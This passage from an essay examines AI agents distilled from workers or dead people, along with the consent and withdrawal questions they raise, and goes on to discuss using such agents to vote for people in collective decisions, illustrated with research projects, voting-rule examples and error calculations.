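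Tomas's feel for dough is harder to assign to either of them. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, argue that a wage pays for labor but does not transfer the tacit judgment a worker develops on the job. They concede that it is often hard to tell whether a skill came from the company's training or the worker's own development. A reasonable compromise might let Joan keep an agent that uses Tomas's work notes to answer questions about the ovens, but not one that uses his private messages or speaks as him.

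She could ask him to sign a consent form before he goes. Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given", and a signature means little if he would lose his job or a good reference by refusing. Workers' reaction to colleague.skill suggests that many would agree only reluctantly. Within days of its success, a woman named Deng released an "anti-distillation" tool, which rewrites a worker's documents to look complete while removing anything valuable. She objected to turning people into files that keep "working for a company forever without compensation", according to Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*. The tool attracted more than four million views, Caixin reports. An employer who pressures staff into consenting may therefore end up with an agent trained on worthless documents.

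Tomas may be freer to withdraw consent than he was to give it, because he depends less on Joan once he has left. A right to withdraw after leaving is therefore especially valuable to workers. But a European employer may claim a legal ground other than consent, such as its legitimate interests. Tomas would then have no consent to withdraw. He would have to object to the processing instead, and the employer could argue that its reasons outweigh his.

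In China, an AI-generated voice or style that people can recognize as a particular person's may infringe that person's rights under the Civil Code. Caixin also reports that the data protection law requires employers to use staff data only as necessary for managing their staff. Imitating someone who has left seems unlikely to qualify. The biggest obstacle is proving the imitation. Li Yao could recognize her own voice, but Tomas would have trouble recognizing his judgment in an agent's advice about proofing times.

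In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, Chen calls the many protections workers seem to have a "rights mirage". Privacy law covers only narrow forms of intrusive collection, and data protection is patchy. Copyright and trade secret law often favor the employer. The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, rarely covers an ordinary person's identity at work. Contract law then treats a worker's agreement as formal consent even when bargaining power is unequal. The argument seems persuasive about what one worker can achieve alone, though it applies less to Li Yao's voice than to Tomas's working habits.

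Chen wants to regulate the practice rather than ban it. He argues that a lack of regulation would also hurt employers, because staff would resist, share less of what they know and invest less in their own skills. He proposes advance notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance. Collective bargaining protects workers from pressure to agree better than another consent form would, because a union can refuse terms that one baker can't. Some experts quoted by Caixin would pay workers "data dividends" from what their extracted skills earn. That would be fairer than paying nothing, but it wouldn't let Tomas stop the agent.

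### When nobody is left to revoke

Somebody published "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" shortly after the Chinese college-admissions adviser Zhang Xuefeng died, when he could no longer authorize it or object to it. Its creator said it drew on his books, interviews and other public material to answer questions in his voice.

Joan's death would end her agent's legal authority to act for her once the agent had notice of it, even under a durable power of attorney. The agent could no longer buy flour for her, but it could go on advising her staff and talking to her sister. Present law gives her little control over that. In *From bones to bytes*, Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) find that neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act gives rights to the dead. The GDPR leaves the matter to each country, so Joan's right to erasure ends when she dies unless national law provides otherwise.

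Some places protect parts of a dead person's identity. Onwurah's briefing cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness that passes to their heirs. Joan's sister could use such a law against a company that used Joan's voice to sell bread, but perhaps not against one that sold Joan's business judgment as anonymous text. Onwurah's own proposal would not require consent for people who have died.

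An Arizona case shows how much influence a simulation of a dead person can have. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, and in 2025 his family showed the sentencing judge a video in which an AI-generated Pelkey spoke. The judge imposed ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). In September 2026 an appeals court overturned the sentence, ruling that the judge had made a "fundamental error" by admitting the video and giving it weight.

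Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, controlled what the avatar said, so it was not a distilled agent. She didn't have it forgive the killer or ask for a particular sentence, since she wasn't sure what her brother would have wanted. If someone had asked a distilled agent whether it forgave the killer, it would probably have answered, unless its builders had taught it to decline.

Cunneen and colleagues propose that people name data trustees and, while alive, make advance data directives that set out what should happen to their data. They also suggest a donor card for people who want to leave their data to others, and a right to have one's digital twin continued or erased after death. Joan might direct that her staff can consult the agent for a year while they learn to run the bakeries, and that her sister must then have it deleted.

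Her sister may find that hard to do if she has been talking to the agent every evening, and the company may earn a fee for each month she delays. An expiry date would help both of them keep to Joan's wishes. The agent would stop on that day unless Joan had authorized an extension, so nobody would have to decide to end it. If no law requires the company to honor the date, it depends on Joan's contract and on someone willing to enforce that contract for her estate. Joan could also have her lawyer hold the key to her encrypted data and destroy the key when the year is up. That would protect her even if another company had bought the business by then, though not against a copy already decrypted.

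## When many people's agents decide together

Suppose Joan's bakeries join a buying cooperative with 1,000 members that must choose between two mills for next year's flour. If every member had a distilled agent, the cooperative could collect all the votes in a minute without disturbing anyone. Joan would then have to consider how the cooperative combines the votes and how well the other 999 agents represent their principals, because both affect the result along with her own agent's vote. Researchers have been building such systems for about a decade, at first with much simpler models of people.

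### Averaging 1.3 million voters

The Moral Machine website asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, for example whether it should hit a wall and kill its passengers or swerve into pedestrians. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could make such choices. They meant it only for emergencies in which every technical solution had failed and the law gave no answer.

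The model of each person was a list of 23 weights, written β, for features such as how many people an option would kill and whether they were crossing legally. If x lists the features of one option and z those of the other, the person chooses x with probability

Φ(β·(x − z))

where β·(x − z) is the difference between the options' weighted scores, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. The researchers picked the weights that made each person's answers most probable.

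A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged all the weights into one list. The system picks the option with the best average score. This can differ from the majority's choice. If three people weight a feature at 1, 1 and −3, the average is negative, although two of the three favor the feature. The difference seems to have mattered little in practice. The averaged model matched a vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options, and 95.1 percent when there were ten.

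The individual models were the weaker part because visitors made only about 14 choices each, too few to determine 23 weights with any confidence. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too little data to model individuals accurately. They also concede that some visitors may have been careless or poorly informed, but they expect much of that noise to cancel out when the models are combined.

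The website was built to study how people make these decisions, and the researchers realized only later that the answers could also be used to automate them. Answering a survey doesn't authorize a model to vote. If the operators had kept each person's weights, they could easily remove a visitor who objected by recalculating the average, without retraining anything. But removing one person in 1.3 million would hardly change the average.

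### Voting on food donations

A later project involved far fewer people and required much more from each. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations that feed people. Each dispatcher matched more than 100 donations to recipients by hand on a busy day. Twenty percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the food. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building models of 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organizations.

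Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. The organizations differed in factors such as travel time, poverty in the neighborhood and weeks since the last delivery. The researchers used the answers to learn a set of weights for each person, much as in the Moral Machine system. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, looked at cases where the rules and the learned weights gave different results, and chose which of the two would represent them.

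Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules even though they matched 76 percent of his answers to new questions and the learned model matched 90 percent. He thought a policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and with his own rules he knew exactly what he was authorizing.

For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets none. Lee and colleagues also asked participants how much each group's votes should count, and all but one thought the weight should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave the staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. There were three staff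 members and six donors, so each staff member's model counted more than eight times as much as each donor's.

Participants generally thought the process was fair, and nearly all were glad that a dispatcher would still make the final choice from a list of twelve recommendations. One volunteer came to trust the organization less when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. She also couldn't tell whether other people had built their models as carefully as she had.

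The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations. It spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had and favored poorer neighborhoods, while the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. All 23 models voted, including those of eight people who had dropped out after the early sessions. Most of the eight had not written rules of their own, and none had chosen between models. Counting their models' votes is harmless in a simulation, but a working system should stop counting a model's vote when the person it represents leaves, unless that person has agreed otherwise.

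### Reaching the same outcome

Researchers then replaced lists of weights with language models that could take part in a discussion. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good digital representative by its effect on the group. Replacing the principal with the agent should leave the expected outcome equally good for everyone involved, even if the agent uses different words than the principal would have.

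The researchers tested the idea on records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the critiques in people's place, but kept the opinions people had written.

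When critiques from the trained models replaced a whole group's critiques, the final statements scored about as well as the originals. Another model produced these scores by estimating how much each participant would agree; the participants themselves weren't asked. Critiques from untrained models led to clearly lower scores, even when they replaced only one person's critique. But when another language model compared the final statements with the originals, the choice of model for a single replaced critique made little difference. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques.

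That last comparison shows a problem with judging representatives by outcomes. If each person has little influence on the result, almost any agent will pass. Joan's vote is one of 1,000, so an agent that flipped a coin would nearly always leave the choice of mill unchanged, but it would not represent her. Even if the cooperative knows that the outcome is right, Joan also needs to know that her agent cast the right vote for her. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations that help to design better procedures, and they do not advocate using them in place of people who are accountable for decisions.

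### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went further in *HABERMOLT* and opened a public website where agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough notes for, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It can also propose a statement for the group to adopt, and it ranks all statements proposed so far. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs, picks the winner.

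By the time of their report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the opinions reflect the underlying model's view of a topic instead of the user's.

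The winning statements did well when compared with statements written in nine other ways, but the judges were language models that read the agents' notes and opinions. The comparison therefore shows that the statements suited the agents, but is weaker evidence that they suited the users.

Habermolt makes withdrawal unusually easy. Users can edit or withdraw an opinion at any time, and the site immediately recounts. A weekly email points each user to something their agent recently did that may misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's notes affects later discussions but doesn't change the opinions the agent has already given elsewhere. The site also has no way to distinguish a user who is correcting the agent's mistake from one who has changed their mind.

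### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

In Joan's cooperative, suppose that 52 percent of members prefer mill A and 48 percent prefer mill B. If a is the share who prefer A, and the agents misreport a share e_A of A's supporters and e_B of B's, the share of votes that A receives is

a(1 − e_A) + (1 − a)e_B

| What happens | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote is correct | 52% | 48% | A |
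| Agents misreport 15% of each side | 51.4% | 48.6% | A |
| Agents misreport 15% of A's supporters and 5% of B's | 46.6% | 53.4% | B |
| Every vote is correct, but a tenth of A's supporters withdraw | 46.8% | 48% | B |

Equal error rates shrink A's expected lead but don't reverse it unless agents are wrong more than half the time. Noise cancels out in this sense, and does so most reliably in large groups. B would still win the contract by chance about three times in ten with 100 members, about one time in ten with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

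The agents in the third row misreport 10.2 percent of all members, compared with 15 percent in the second row, but they still choose the wrong mill. If the cooperative chose agents by average accuracy, it would therefore choose the worse set. The cooperative needs the error rate for members on each side. Adding more members would not help, because a shared bias doesn't cancel out.

Such a bias is plausible when many agents run on the same few language models. In Fell's study of household energy, the agents' answers were markedly more alike than those of the 12 people they represented. Answers from general models that aren't imitating individuals also show less disagreement than people's. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney dilemmas, 17.3 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent of the models'. An agent with nothing relevant in its data may fall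 back on the same defaults. If mill B is organic and the underlying model tends to favor organic food, the agents of A's supporters will make more mistakes than the agents of B's.

A tilt toward the majority view would not change the winner of a simple vote, but it could still harm the minority. If the cooperative split its orders between the mills in proportion to the votes, a minority whose share of the votes fell from 17 percent to 3 percent would lose most of the flour it voted for.

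Uneven withdrawal can change the result even if no agent is faulty. A loses if more than 40 of its 520 supporters withdraw and nobody else does, which might happen if A is popular with older bakers who distrust AI. If those members vote in person instead, the result returns to 52 to 48. Voting in person should therefore be at least as easy as switching off the agent.

### What a member authorizes

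Even if every agent is perfect, the cooperative must still choose a rule for combining their preferences, and that rule can decide the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three mills.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
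|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff first removes C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs elects B. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B.

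Every rule has such trade-offs. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets a short list of reasonable conditions for combining people's rankings into one. Whoever picks the rule therefore makes a choice about values, and Joan should know what that choice is before her agent votes.

The list of options can also change the result. Suppose 60 of 100 members prefer mill A to mill B. A beats B in a Borda count by 60 points to 40. Now somebody adds a contract with mill B that differs only in its delivery day, and everyone ranks it just below the original. A gets 120 points and the original contract with B gets 140, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. The Schulze method resists this trick. Agents can write many similar proposals with little effort, so the cooperative should decide who may add options and merge near-duplicates.

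Joan may therefore have given permission for her own model without agreeing to the rule. The participants in Pittsburgh got a plain description of the Borda count and a say in the voting weights, which is more than most people would get. Even so, the shelter director accepted the rule partly because, in his words, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". Showing members a case like the one with 23 voters would give them a better basis for agreeing. If the cooperative later changed the rule or the weights, it would need to ask for their agreement again.

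She doesn't have to authorize the outcome separately, because she accepted when she joined the cooperative that she would sometimes be outvoted. She would be bound in the same way if everyone voted by hand. But this applies only to people who have joined a group. Visitors to the Moral Machine website could at most authorize models of themselves, and their agreement gives a car no authority over a pedestrian who never visited it.

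### Withdrawing before and after the vote

Company law offers one model for withdrawal. A shareholder who appoints a proxy can usually revoke the appointment until the vote, by sending a later instruction or voting in person, but once the vote is cast it stands.

Another model is liquid democracy, in which people pass their votes to others, who may pass them on. Conitzer and colleagues suggest it as one way to choose who gives feedback to AI systems. With instant recall, Joan could take her vote back at any moment before a count, even if it had passed through three other members. A proxy for one meeting expires afterward, but a standing delegation continues until she recalls it, and by then her values may have changed. Recall also helps only those who notice they need it, and Habermolt's experience suggests few will. A sensible compromise would be for the cooperative to send each member the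 agent's intended vote a week ahead, accept changes until a fixed deadline, and let each permission expire after a year.

If Joan changes her mind after the deadline, her withdrawal should apply only to later votes. Her agent had her authority when it voted, and the mill and the other members have since made plans. Reopening the decision whenever somebody withdrew would also invite abuse. If the rules required a minimum turnout, the losing side could withdraw together and void the result.

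The cooperative has a better reason to reopen the decision if the agents misreported people's views, but correcting only the votes that people complain about can turn a right result into a wrong one. In the second row of the voting table, A wins by 514 votes to 486, but the agents have wrongly counted 78 of A's supporters for B and 72 of B's for A. B's supporters have more reason to check their votes because B lost. If only those 72 complain, correcting their votes gives B a win by 558 to 442, even though most members prefer A.

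An audit of randomly chosen members avoids this. Before announcing the result, the cooperative could ask 200 of them how they want to vote and compare their answers with their agents' votes. If the errors were even, it would expect to find about 16 of A's supporters counted for B and 14 of B's counted for A. With the uneven errors in the third row, the numbers would be about 16 and 5, which would strongly suggest that the errors favored B. The cooperative could then ask everyone to vote in person.

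The cooperative should do this before it signs anything. After that, the mill may have bought grain and turned away other customers because of a vote it had no way to check. The contract should normally stand, and members who want the other mill can seek a new vote when it ends or offer to pay to end it early. Members can more freely reopen a decision that is easy to reverse, such as the delivery day.

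If the agents of 30 former members were still running, their votes were never valid because nobody had authorized them. The cooperative should remove those votes and recount, even if no one complains. The mill would still deserve protection if it had relied on the original result in good faith.

### Whether a modeled vote is participation

Conitzer and colleagues argue that combining people's views is already unavoidable in AI. Companies train language models on human judgments about which answers are better, so someone has to decide whom to ask and how to settle disagreements. Making these decisions openly, with methods that social choice theorists have studied for decades, should be fairer and win wider acceptance. They add that asking a broader range of people reduces the chance of missing something important.

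A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the argument by showing which rule companies use when they don't choose one. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the standard training method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. People who rate a chatbot's answers are therefore taking part in something like an election without being told its rule. The method also shares the Borda count's vulnerability to near-duplicate answers and its preference for broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The survey also warns that a fair way of combining ratings doesn't guarantee that the finished system will behave accordingly.

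This is a good argument for combining real people's judgments carefully. It supports letting their models vote less directly, because a person can take part in a decision in ways that a model can't on their behalf. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's views through an exchange of reasons, and that Habermolt leaves most of that exchange to the agents. Joan's agent might receive an excellent argument for mill A without Joan ever learning of it.

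Participants in the Pittsburgh project learned from spending hours building models and comparing them with other people's. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and began to doubt it when she saw their models. Several participants came to appreciate how hard the dispatchers' choices were. A company that built the same models from old messages might get similar votes, but the participants would not have learned any of this. The clients who ate the food had no models, and the researchers relied on the organizations' staff to speak for them.

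The people in charge may also use modeled votes to make their decisions look legitimate. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organizations may ignore or misuse the public's input, or treat it as permission for bad outcomes. Agents make this easier because a manager could claim that all 1,000 members took part when most didn't know there was a vote.

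How much these objections matter depends on what would happen without the agents. In Pittsburgh, nobody could ask 23 people about each of 100 donations a day, so the alternative was a dispatcher choosing alone, and the models gave people an influence they would not otherwise have had. The cooperative's members, however, can vote on a mill themselves once a year, and agents would add little except the votes of people who don't care enough to answer. The cooperative could reasonably let agents settle small daily questions and leave the yearly contract to its members.

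If it does use agents for a larger decision, it should publish how many members voted in person, how many approved their agent's vote, and how many never looked at it. A result of 520 to 480 means much less if members never looked at 900 of those votes.
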